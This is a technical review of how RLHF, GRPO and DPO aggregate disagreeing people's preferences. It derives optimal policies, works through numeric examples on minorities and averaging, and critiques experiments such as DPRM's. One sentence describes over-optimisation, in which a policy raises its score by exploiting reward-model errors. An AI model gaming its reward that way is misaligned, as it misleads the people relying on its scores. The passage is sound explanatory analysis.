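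Li and colleagues propose that future work use *distributional reinforcement learning* to give the policy update the whole distribution. They expect this to provide a richer signal and smoother optimisation. In the standard version of this method, the critic learns a distribution of future rewards, but the agent still chooses actions by their mean. Learning the distribution might make the critic more accurate, but the policy would be no more sensitive to disagreement unless the developer also replaced the mean with another summary of the distribution.

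### The optimal policy

The best policy for the expected reward has an exact formula. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r̄(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy:

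$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\bar r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

Training on the expected reward therefore moves the policy towards a fixed target. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) shows that the target is always fixed when the objective only maximises a reward, but changes with the policy's current answers when the objective rewards variety.

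The formula also shows how strongly β affects the policy. The odds of one response against another are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their mean rewards. At β = 0.25, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 55. An error of 0.1 in a predicted mean multiplies the odds by about 1.5, even before optimisation shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

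### A geometric mean of policies

Each user type also has its own optimal policy, π_k, which a developer would get by training on that type's rewards alone. Raising each of these policies to the power of the type's share and multiplying them together gives

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{p_k} = \prod_k\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}}{Z_k}\right]^{p_k} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}}{\prod_k Z_k^{p_k}}$$

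The shares add up to 1, so the reference policy appears exactly once. The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities add up to 1 gives π*. The best single policy for the population is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the policies that would be best for each type.

Statisticians call this way of combining probabilities *logarithmic opinion pooling*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) uses the term for how RLHF combines the reference policy with the reward. The same algebra applies within the population, where each type's policy is one of the opinions.

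A geometric mean is low whenever one of its components is very low. If 60% of people would have a policy give some response 72% of the time and the other 40% would have it appear 1% of the time, the geometric mean before rescaling is about 13%, while the ordinary average is 44%. Strong dislike thus works as a partial veto. The objective has the same property when written in terms of the types' policies:

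$$J(\pi) = \beta\sum_k p_k\log Z_k - \beta\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The best policy minimises its average divergence from the types' own policies. This divergence is largest when the policy often gives responses that a type would almost never want.

In the following example, the population has two types and the reference policy gives three responses with equal probability.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
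|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A (60%) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Reward for type B (40%) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Mean reward** | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Best policy for type A, β = 1 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Best policy for type B, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| **Best policy for the population, β = 1** | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Best policy for the population, β = 0.25** | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.91 |

At β = 1, the exponentials of the three means are 1.49, 0.67 and 2.72. They add up to 4.88, and dividing by that sum gives the probabilities in the table. The geometric means of the two types' policies are 0.146, 0.065 and 0.265, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities.

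The third response is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest mean and the population's policy gives it most often. The effect is stronger at β = 0.25. Each type's own policy would then give the third response less than 2% of the time, since each has a favourite that it values 1 point more. The population's policy gives it 91% of the time. (A mixture that picked a type at random and then used that type's policy would still give it less than 2% of the time.)

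In this example, a weaker penalty helps the minority. Type B's average reward is 0.33 under the reference policy, 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.75 at β = 0.25. At β = 1 the policy still gives the first response almost a third of the time, which lowers type B's average reward by more than the compromise raises it. Without the third response, the policy at β = 0.25 would give type A's favourite 96% of the time, and type B's average reward would be −1.84.

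### Using one person's reward at a time

The optimal policy depends on the mean reward r̄, but training doesn't have to compute r̄. A developer with a separate reward model for each of a thousand people could draw one person at random for each response and use that person's reward. The expected value of that reward is r̄, and the policy gradient is linear in the reward, so the expected gradient is the same as when training on r̄ directly.

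However, drawing people at random makes the gradient noisier. In the example with two types, the mean rewards of the three responses have a variance of 0.33 under the reference policy. The rewards of randomly drawn people have a variance of 2.89, almost nine times as large, because each person's reward for the first two responses is either 2 or −2. This noise is unnecessary in DPRM, where calculating the mean takes only six multiplications. Drawing people at random makes more sense when running every person's reward model would take a lot of compute. If the developer compares several responses to a prompt, having the same person score all of them removes the noise from some people giving higher scores in general.

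This only works if the training algorithm uses the rewards linearly. GRPO doesn't, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two, the response with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the size of the gap.

In the case of the Pell Grant, a mention of the grant was worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%. Suppose that GRPO compares an answer that mentions it with one that doesn't, and that one randomly chosen student scores both. The expected advantage of the mention is

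$$0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times(-1) = -0.6$$

The mean reward is 1.2 higher with the mention, but training makes the mention less likely. The developer has turned the rewards back into votes by drawing one student and then normalising. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would fix this. The expected advantage would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6, which is half the mean gap, as it should be in a group of two.

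### Normalising before or after averaging

The same problem arises when a developer uses everyone's rewards but standardises each person's scores before averaging them. Suppose two people with equal weight score two responses. The first gives them 4 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person's score | 4 | 0 |
| Second person's score | 0 | 1 |
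| **Mean of the scores** | 2 | 0.5 |
| First person, standardised | +1 | −1 |
| Second person, standardised | −1 | +1 |
| **Mean of the standardised scores** | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rewards first favours the first response by 1.5. Standardising each person's rewards first gives a tie, because it discards the information that the first person cares four times as much.

For a group of responses, let m_k and s_k be the mean and standard deviation of type k's rewards, and let s be the standard deviation of the average rewards. The two orders give these advantages:

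$$A_i^{\text{average first}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_k p_k\,(r_{k,i}-m_k), \qquad A_i^{\text{standardise first}} = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{s_k}\,(r_{k,i}-m_k)$$

Averaging the types' rewards before standardising divides them all by the same number, so each type keeps its weight relative to the others. Standardising each type's rewards before averaging gives type k a weight of p_k/s_k, which is smaller for types whose rewards vary more. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves the equivalent result for control problems with several objectives, and notes that these weights change as the policy changes.

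The two types in the earlier example show the drift. Under the uniform reference policy, both have a standard deviation of 1.70, so the weights are 60% and 40% as intended. Under the best policy for β = 1, the standard deviations are 1.24 for type A and 1.51 for type B, and the weights become 65% and 35%. The majority's influence increases as the policy moves towards the majority's tastes, even though nobody's opinions and none of the training settings have changed.

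Standardising first is defensible when the rewards measure different qualities of a response, such as accuracy and format. *GDPO* (2026) argues that adding such rewards before normalising discards useful distinctions, and its experiments produced many more distinct advantages when each reward was normalised separately. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding first gives the same update to every combination of rewards with the same weighted sum, and describes this as a loss of information about trade-offs.

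When the rewards belong to people, the expected reward depends only on their weighted sum, so a response that pleases 90% of people and badly misleads the rest should get the same update as a cautious one with the same mean. A developer who dislikes that outcome disagrees with the objective itself. Standardising the rewards isn't a principled remedy, because it adds another rule for comparing people, similar to rescaling everybody's utilities to the same range, and that rule varies with the batch.

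Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, normalise rewards by the past mean and standard deviation of each preference group. They find that ordinary GRPO favours dominant preferences, and their version was more accurate at predicting which of four films a user would watch next (65.8% against 63.8%). But their policy receives the user's preferences as an input, so it can answer each group differently instead of averaging across groups. In a single policy for everyone, their method would give type k a weight of p_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the type's past standard deviation. These weights would be steadier than ones calculated from each batch, but they still wouldn't equal the population shares.

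### What GRPO's scaling does to the optimum

Averaging rewards across people first preserves the balance between them on each prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation still distorts the balance between prompts. If two responses have mean rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, as it would if their means were 4 and 0. Small gaps in the mean are common on prompts that divide people, because opposing rewards cancel out. On those prompts, GRPO pushes the policy hard towards a response that is barely better on average, and a small error in the reward model may determine which response it favours.

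Vojnovic and Yun conclude that GRPO in its original form doesn't reach the exponential formula for π*, even with perfect rewards. There are two reasons. One is the division by the standard deviation. The other is GRPO's KL penalty, which has the correct value when the policy has just generated its samples but the wrong gradient. In effect it penalises the divergence from the reference policy to the tuned policy, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of KL(π‖π_ref). With large groups, training settles where

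$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

Here A(y) is the standardised advantage of response y under the final policy. In the example with two types at β = 1, the three probabilities are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73, whereas the correct formula gives 0.31, 0.14 and 0.56. Doubling everyone's rewards would leave the first set unchanged, so β no longer sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy in units of reward. A popular software library uses a default β of 0.04, and Vojnovic and Yun expect the reward to dominate the reference policy at that setting.

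Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's optimum is the RLHF formula again if GRPO only subtracts the group mean and uses the direct KL divergence. PPO implementations may also standardise advantages, but usually over a whole batch of prompts. This mostly acts like changing β for the entire run and doesn't favour one prompt over another.

### Relabelling comparisons by the mean reward

A developer can also train on the expected reward without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Taking the formula's logarithm for two responses and subtracting gives

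$$h_\pi(y,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}, \qquad h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \bar r(y)-\bar r(y')$$

The policy's probabilities imply a gap in reward, h, between two responses. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(h), and adjusts the policy until the implied gaps fit the comparisons. When the comparisons are pooled from people who disagree, DPO fits the win rates, so the implied gaps aren't the population's average reward gaps.

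Shirali and colleagues suggest that the developer relabel every pair using the averaged outputs of the separate reward models for each type, and then run ordinary DPO. This method requires no critic and no new responses during training.

The relabelling should preserve the size of the gap in mean reward as well as its direction. In the example with two types, the third response has a mean reward 0.6 higher than the first, so it should win the relabelled comparison with probability σ(0.6) = 65%. With the original labels it would win 54% of the time. If the developer instead always marks the response with the higher mean as the winner, DPO will keep widening the gap past 0.6 by making the losing response less likely. The same will happen if the true gap is only 0.06. Drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, or using that probability directly in the loss, avoids the problem.

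DPO also learns only from responses that are already in the dataset, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling new responses from the current policy and scoring them. Relabelling the dataset corrects whose preferences count, but it can't provide evidence about responses outside it.

### Correcting the loss for disagreement

Shirali and colleagues also derive a loss that needs no reward models for separate types. Let Δ̄ be the mean reward gap between two responses. A second-order approximation to the population's win rate is

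$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$$

DPO keeps only the first term. The second term is negative when Δ̄ is positive, because disagreement moves the win rate towards an even split. The corrected loss replaces Δ̄ with the policy's implied gap h and estimates the variance from pairs of comparisons by the same annotator. A multiplier α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 1 gives the approximation above.

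For the third and first responses in the example, type A's gap is −1 and type B's is 3. The true mean gap is 0.6 and the win rate is 54.2%. Ordinary DPO, fitted to this pair alone, gives a gap of 0.17. The corrected loss gives 0.32, which is clearly better but still only about half the true value, largely because the method estimates the variance at the true mean as 2.1 when it is 3.8.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in their simulation with 40 responses, where ordinary DPO had favoured the compromise in the middle. At α = 1, the policy already favoured the two outer responses, as the optimal policy does, and larger values of α made it favour them more strongly. This result is consistent with the example, since a larger multiplier would help a correction that tends to be too small. But a suitable α depends on how people disagree, which a developer usually doesn't know.

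### Why an exact direct loss wastes data

With a label from every type on every pair, Shirali and colleagues can reach the optimal policy exactly. Their loss for n equally common types is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma\big(n\,h_\pi(y,y')\big) & \text{if every type chooses } y\\[2pt] -\log\sigma\big(n\,h_\pi(y',y)\big) & \text{if every type chooses } y'\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

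The factor n appears because the odds of unanimous agreement depend on the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is n times their mean. The last line discards every pair on which anyone disagrees.

The theorem that any exact direct loss must discard these pairs applies when there are more than three types, all equally common, and each type labels every pair according to a Bradley-Terry model. The total loss must also be an average over the labelled pairs, and it must depend on the prompt and responses only through the responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

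Many different populations have the same mean gap and therefore the same optimal policy. With four types, for example, the gaps might all be 1, or they might be 4, 0, 0 and 0. A correct loss must have a zero average gradient at the same policy in both cases. The ratio between the two kinds of unanimous result is the same in both, since it depends only on the sum of the gaps, but the frequencies of the mixed results depend on how the gaps are divided among the types. The gradients can therefore cancel in every such population only if the mixed results contribute nothing to them.

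The theorem does not apply to relabelling, because relabelling uses more than the policy's probabilities. A separate reward model can learn what type A likes from all of type A's labels, including those on which the other types disagree. DPO then gets this information through the averages.

In their chatbot experiment with three simulated types, Shirali and colleagues also trained policies directly. Policies trained by ordinary DPO on anonymous labels ranked 67.4% of test pairs correctly by the true average reward, and those trained with the exact loss on unanimous labels ranked 71.7%. Even the reward model trained on anonymous labels had reached 89.6%. These figures don't measure the quality of a policy's answers, because a policy can write good answers even when its probabilities rank other models' answers poorly. But they suggest that a developer who needs an accurate average should estimate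 it with a reward model, even when using DPO for the rest of the training.

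## Measured results against a single reward model

A policy trained on the expected reward should answer differently from a standard one when people disagree, but only experiments can show whether people prefer its answers. Li and colleagues tested a complete pipeline, and one version of their method clearly beat standard RLHF. The two systems also learned from different labels, though, so averaging over people may not explain the improvement. Other experiments isolate the effect of averaging better, but they mostly use simulated annotators and test the reward model without training a policy on it.

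### Five systems judged at once

Li and colleagues trained DPRM, their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, on 24,000 simulated rating distributions. They used it to tune OPT policies with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion. For each policy they compared five systems: one without reinforcement learning, one that used a Bradley-Terry reward model, and three that used DPRM trained with cross-entropy, a Wasserstein distance or the optimal transport loss. All three DPRM systems trained the policy on the mean of the predicted distribution.

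Judges ranked the five responses to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the system with the top-ranked response won. By chance, each system would win 20% of the time. On 1,000 held-out prompts of the kind used in training, personas played by a commercial language model favoured the optimal transport version for all three policies. The Llama 2 systems also answered prompts from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and both personas and people judged the responses.

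| System (Llama 2) | Human judges | Average of seven personas | Range across personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.6% | 14.5% | 12.7–16.4% |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 17.0% | 20.7% | 17.8–25.5% |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 17.8% | 16.7% | 10.8–20.4% |
| DPRM, Wasserstein | 21.9% | 19.0% | 15.2–22.1% |
| DPRM, optimal transport | 29.7% | 29.1% | 24.6–31.3% |

The optimal transport version came first with the human judges and every persona. Its share was lowest with the kindergarten teacher and highest with the CEO and the artist. Li and colleagues don't report how many people judged or how many prompts they saw. Even a modest study could have established this lead, since about 110 independent judgements would be enough to distinguish 29.7% from 17.0% at the 95% confidence level.

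If training on the average reward is what helps, the results of the other two DPRM versions are harder to explain, because they also trained on it. Human judges put the cross-entropy version only 0.8 percentage points above the Bradley-Terry baseline, a gap that would take about 21,000 judgements to confirm. On average, the personas preferred the baseline to both the cross-entropy and the Wasserstein versions.

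The gap between the Wasserstein and optimal transport versions is also surprising. Li and colleagues define the Wasserstein loss by raising distances to a power p and taking the p-th root of the total cost. They don't give p, but if p = 1 and both losses use the same distances between scores, the two losses are identical. Yet the human judges' shares differ by almost 8 points. Some of that difference could be luck in training, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much.

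Counting first places is also an odd way to measure how well a system maximises mean reward. In the earlier example with two user types, the response with the highest mean reward was neither type's favourite. A policy that always gave this response would win no first places against two policies that each gave one type's favourite. The judges ranked all five responses, so the same data could have shown how often each system beat each of the others, but the paper reports only first places.

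### Scores from the reward model used in training

Li and colleagues also had DPRM predict how the population would rate each system's responses to unseen prompts. They highlight the share of ratings in the best category, "helpful and harmless". The objective was the mean, which follows from multiplying each predicted share by its category's score. For the 2.7-billion-parameter policy tuned with optimal transport, the six terms are

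$$0.300 + 0.284 - 0.096 - 0.014 - 0.008 - 0.052 \approx 0.41$$

The same calculation gives approximate means for the other systems.

| System | OPT, 2.7 billion | OPT, 6.7 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| DPRM, Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPRM, optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

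For the smallest policy, the optimal transport version scores 0.17 higher than the Bradley-Terry baseline. About a third of this gain comes from the worst category, "unhelpful and harmful", whose share falls from 3.6% to 1.7%. That category scores −3, so a small change in its share moves the mean a lot. The cross-entropy version has a slightly higher mean than the optimal transport version but a smaller share in the best category.

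These scores are weak evidence that people would prefer the DPRM policies' answers. PPO trained those policies to score well on DPRM, while the baseline policy was trained on a different reward model, so a higher DPRM score mostly confirms that training worked. Part of the higher score may come from *over-optimisation*, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors without giving answers that people like better.

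The baseline scores below the untuned model for both OPT policies. Standard RLHF may have gone badly in these runs, or the baseline's training labels may reflect a different standard for good answers than DPRM's scores do. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

For Llama 2, the only policy that people judged, the optimal transport version leads the baseline by only 0.03. DPRM also scores the cross-entropy version below the untuned model, but human judges put it above, though on different prompts.

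### Other explanations for DPRM's lead

The human judgements are the strongest evidence that the optimal transport policy gave better answers than the baseline. They don't show why, because the two systems differed in more than how they combined opinions.

The most important difference is in the labels. The baseline learned from which response in each pair was preferred, while DPRM learned from a commercial language model's much more detailed assessments of how helpful each response was and whether it was harmful. A small reward model would have learned a lot from these labels even if every persona had agreed. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called *distillation*, and it often improves a small model without any averaging over people.

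The personas who judged the responses had also helped label the training data. They came from the same language model, so a policy trained partly on their labels had an advantage when they judged it. This can't explain the whole result, because the cross-entropy and Wasserstein versions should have had the same advantage, and the human judges did no labelling. But it means that the agreement of seven personas adds little to the human result.

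The policies may also have moved different distances from the reference policy. A Bradley-Terry reward isn't on the same scale as DPRM's, which runs from −3 to 1, so the same KL coefficient β can penalize one system weakly and the other strongly. The paper doesn't report the final KL divergences, which would show whether this happened.

The human judges followed written criteria for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the paper doesn't describe who the judges were. The experiment is therefore evidence about general answer quality. It doesn't show that average satisfaction rose in any particular population, because it didn't specify one, as Wu and Bodhwani ask.

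### Three artificial preferences for length

Shirali and colleagues designed the population in their chatbot experiment, so they could measure agreement with the true average. They relabelled response pairs from Anthropic's preference data using three simulated types of annotator, one preferring long conversations, one short and one medium-length. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B both as a reward model and as a directly tuned policy, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters. They trained the baseline on anonymous labels and the alternative on labels on which all three types agreed.

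| Model | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Directly tuned policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Each percentage is the share of test pairs that a model ranked in the same order as the true mean reward, averaged over five training runs. The gain of 4.3 points is 368 more correct pairs out of about 8,600. It removes 41% of the reward model's errors but only 13% of the policy's.

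Some of the gain probably comes from cleaner labels and not from a better target. Suppose that one response has a mean reward 0.5 higher than the other. When all three types agree, they choose the better response 82% of the time:

$$\sigma(3\times 0.5) = 0.82 \qquad\qquad \sigma(0.5) = 0.62$$

The second figure is how often one annotator would choose it if everyone had the same reward gap of 0.5. Unanimous labels would therefore be more accurate even in a population with no disagreement about rewards. Each unanimous label also took at least three judgements. A baseline with the same total number of anonymous judgements would have had far more data, which might have closed part of the gap in results.

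The simulation leaves out most of what makes real disagreement difficult. Length is easy for a language model to detect, and the content of an answer didn't matter to these annotators. The annotator types were known and equally common, and the annotators chose exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model. Real minorities may be small, hard to identify and much more strongly affected than the majority.

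The score also counts every pair equally, so a mistake that barely harms the population counts as much as one that harms it seriously. Because the policies only ranked existing responses, the experiment can't show how much the average user would benefit.

### Digital twins

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. They can't do this for every population, so they assume that people's rewards for a response are spread symmetrically around the mean. Two responses with the same mean then each win half the time, and raising a response's mean raises its win rate. So if one response wins more than half of its comparisons with another, it has the higher mean.

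Their *sign estimator* uses this fact by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts only whether the reward model picks the winner. The Bradley-Terry loss also fits the size of each win rate, which depends on how much people disagree. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards and normally distributed data, the Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to annotators whose choices are uncertain than to those with strong preferences.

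One experiment compared the sign estimator with standard RLHF on *digital twins*, simulated annotators calibrated to real users, whose preferences were not forced to be symmetrical. Each method learned a vector of weights for different features of a response. The angle between the learned vector and the population's average vector fell from 63° with standard RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also compared well with methods that track individual annotators.

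Standard RLHF looks worse when measured by angle than by disagreement rate. If responses varied equally in every direction, a 63° error would reverse about 35% of comparisons. The measured rate was 12%, which suggests that most of the error was in features that rarely determined the outcome of comparisons in the data.

The symmetry assumption fails in cases where the mean matters most. Aouad and colleagues criticise standard RLHF with an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one response, by a reward of 1, and the other 30% strongly oppose it. That response wins more than 51% of comparisons however strong the opposition is, so the sign estimator would choose it, as standard RLHF does. The experiment also tests only the learned rewards, not the answers of a policy trained on them.

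### Results with real annotators

Real people's choices are much harder to predict than simulated preferences for length. *PEBS* trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pooled comparisons from the PRISM dataset and tested it on 278 people whose labels were not used in training. The model predicted 64.0% of their 5,402 choices, about three points more than a model with half a billion parameters. The 89.6% in the length experiment measured agreement with a known average, so it isn't comparable with the 64.0%. The average reward of PRISM's participants is unknown, and even a perfect model of it would often fail to predict one person's choice.

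One comparison on real ratings found no advantage for the mean. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues' regression on ratings predicted annotators' preferences no better than their Bradley-Terry model did. The Bradley-Terry model is designed to predict choices, so the regression could still estimate average reward better. But the result suggests that training on ratings is unlikely to improve accuracy on ordinary preference tests.

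Using annotators' identities can improve a policy's score without moving it closer to the population's average. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to labels from those with low estimates. It compares ordinary DPO with this reliability-weighted version, using MultiPref labels from 227 human annotators. Weighting raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges answers, from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

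These gains are about as large as those in the length experiment, but they come from nearly the opposite principle. *RE-PO* found a reliable majority of annotators and a substantial tail to discount. Some annotators in the tail may have been careless, but others may have had unusual tastes, and the expected reward would count those people in full. A higher score on an automatic benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a policy represents people better.

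Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained policies on an average of rewards from real groups. They used PPO to tune Gemma-2B-it on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, treating each country as a group. The policy had to predict how popular each answer was or rank the answers, and a separate model for each country scored how well the prediction matched that country's opinions. They also tried using the minimum, the maximum or a rule that favoured countries with low past scores instead of the average.

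Their baseline had only supervised training, so the experiment doesn't test whether averaging beats standard RLHF with pooled labels. The average gives every country the same weight, whatever its population. The supervised baseline scored 0.83–0.98 on their fairness index, and the rule favouring low-scoring countries reached about 0.99 with two of the rewards. But the index measures only how similar the countries' scores are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect 1. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar design, with PPO and rewards from each group, to study the trade-off between average and worst-group performance.

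Limited data is another reason why averaging separate reward models might not help. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that personalised models fit each person better but have less data to learn from. The shortage of data matters less when a developer needs only the average. Four reward models that each learn from a quarter of the labels have roughly twice the sampling error of a pooled model, but if their errors are independent, averaging the models brings the error back to about the pooled model's level. This works only if every group has enough labels to fit a model.

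The table puts the direct comparisons together. Higher is better except for disagreement.

| Experiment | Source of judgements | Measure | Single reward or ordinary DPO | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, optimal transport policy | Human judges | First places among five systems | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Li and colleagues, cross-entropy policy | Human judges | First places among five systems | 17.0% | 17.8% |
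| Li and colleagues, cross-entropy policy | Seven simulated personas | First places among five systems | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| Shirali and colleagues, reward model | Three simulated types | Agreement with true mean | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Shirali and colleagues, directly tuned policy | Three simulated types | Agreement with true mean | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Aouad and colleagues, reward model | Digital twins | Disagreement with population | 12% | 8% |
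| Zhang and colleagues, regression on ratings | HelpSteer2 annotators | Predicted preferences | 68% | 67.5% |
| *RE-PO*, Llama-3-8B (does not target the mean) | MultiPref annotators; automatic judge | Length-controlled win rate | 36.7% | 41.1% |

### A comparison that would isolate the average

None of these experiments compares two policies trained on the same people's judgements, one using the mean and the other using pooled comparisons, by having new members of that population rate the answers. A developer could do this with DPRM's six categories. Ten people would rate both responses to each training prompt. One reward model would learn the mean of the ten scores. The other would learn from comparisons derived from the same ratings, so someone who gave the first response a 1 and the second a 0.5 would count as preferring the first.

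The developer would start both reward models from the same language model and train both policies on the same prompts with the same algorithm. The developer would adjust β separately for each policy so that both ended at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

Another test would keep one trained DPRM and give PPO the score of the most likely category instead of the mean. It would take less compute, but the mean would probably win simply because it gives a finer signal. For an average response in these experiments, DPRM puts more than half the probability on "neutral and harmless", so scoring by the most likely category would give most responses the same reward of 0.5 and leave the policy little to learn from.

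The test should separate prompts on which people agree from those on which they don't. When everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the mean reward and the pooled comparisons produce that order too, so a large gain on those prompts would suggest another cause, such as the size of the rewards. On disputed prompts, the policy trained on the mean reward should get a higher average rating, even if it wins fewer head-to-head comparisons.

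The new raters would score both policies' answers on the scale used in training. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the study would need about 17,000 ratings of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, the size DPRM's scores suggest for Llama 2. It would need only about 175 ratings of each to detect a gap of 0.3 on disputed prompts with the same probability.

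## Minorities, and alternatives to the mean

A policy can raise the average rating of its answers and still leave some people much worse off. Whether training on the mean helps a minority depends on how strongly its members feel compared with everyone else. Suppose that a share p of people prefer one response by a reward gap of g, and the rest prefer another by a gap of h. The minority's choice has the higher mean reward when

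$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h$$

A minority of 10% therefore has to care more than nine times as much as the majority, and a minority of 20% more than four times as much. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example meet this condition, because they are 20% of the customers and the grant matters ten times as much to them. The 10% of people who find a joke offensive also meet it, because their reward gap is 21 times the majority's. Borda count, which standard RLHF follows, favours the majority in both cases.

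### Equal stakes and extreme scores

When both sides care equally, the larger side wins. In this example, two types have opposite favourites and neither gets anything from the compromise.

| | Type A's favourite | Type B's favourite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (60%) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Type B (40%) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Mean reward** | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, type A's favourite gets a weight of e⁴ = 54.6, type B's favourite e⁻⁴ = 0.02 and the compromise e⁰ = 1. The tuned policy therefore gives type A's favourite 98% of the time. Type B's average reward falls from 0 under the reference policy to −1.96, while type A's rises to 1.96. The compromise would have the highest mean only if both types valued it at more than 0.4.

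Even a small majority gets its favourite response most of the time. The policy would give each response a third of the time if the types were equally common, but it would give type A's favourite 87% of the time if type A made up 55% of the population.

How unfair this is depends on whether the same people lose on other prompts. If each person is in the majority on 60% of prompts, each has an average reward of 0.39. If the same 40% of people lose every time, their average is −1.96. The population's mean is 0.39 in both cases, so they score equally on the objective.

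Counting intensity can also give a small group too much power. If 5% of people object to a response by 40 points, they outweigh the other 95%, who prefer it by 2. The objectors might have an urgent need, hold a fanatical opinion, or be lying, and the mean counts all three the same way. To discourage lying, Park and colleagues design a mechanism in which labelers report probabilities over answers and bear costs chosen to make honest reports their best strategy.

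A bounded scale limits how far extreme scores can move the mean. On the scale of the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), the largest possible gap between the scores of two answers is 4 points and the smallest is 0.5. A group with less than a ninth of the population can therefore never overturn a preference that everybody else shares. This prevents a fanatical 5% from overruling everyone else, but it also leaves a minority of that size unprotected when an answer badly misleads them.

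### DPRM's claim about majorities

Li and colleagues claim that if a larger percentage of the population favours one of two responses, DPRM gives that response the higher reward. Two responses are enough for a counterexample. Response B, from the earlier example, gets a 1 from 20% of people and a 0.5 from the other 80%, so its mean is 0.60. Response C gets a 1 from 85% and a −3 from 15%, so its mean is only 0.40, even though at least 65% of people prefer it to B.

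$$\bar r(C) = 0.85\times 1 + 0.15\times(-3) = 0.40$$

Anyone who gives C a 1 and B a 0.5 prefers C. Since 85% give C a 1 and only 20% give B a 1, at least 65% of people prefer C. Only the 15% who give C a −3 prefer B. At least four times as many people prefer C as prefer B, but B has the higher expected reward. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of B against C by 7.4.

The proof is circular because it equates wider acceptance with a smaller transport distance from unanimous approval, which is equivalent to a higher mean. The claim does hold in some special cases, such as when everyone agrees on which response is better or when people use only two of the scores.

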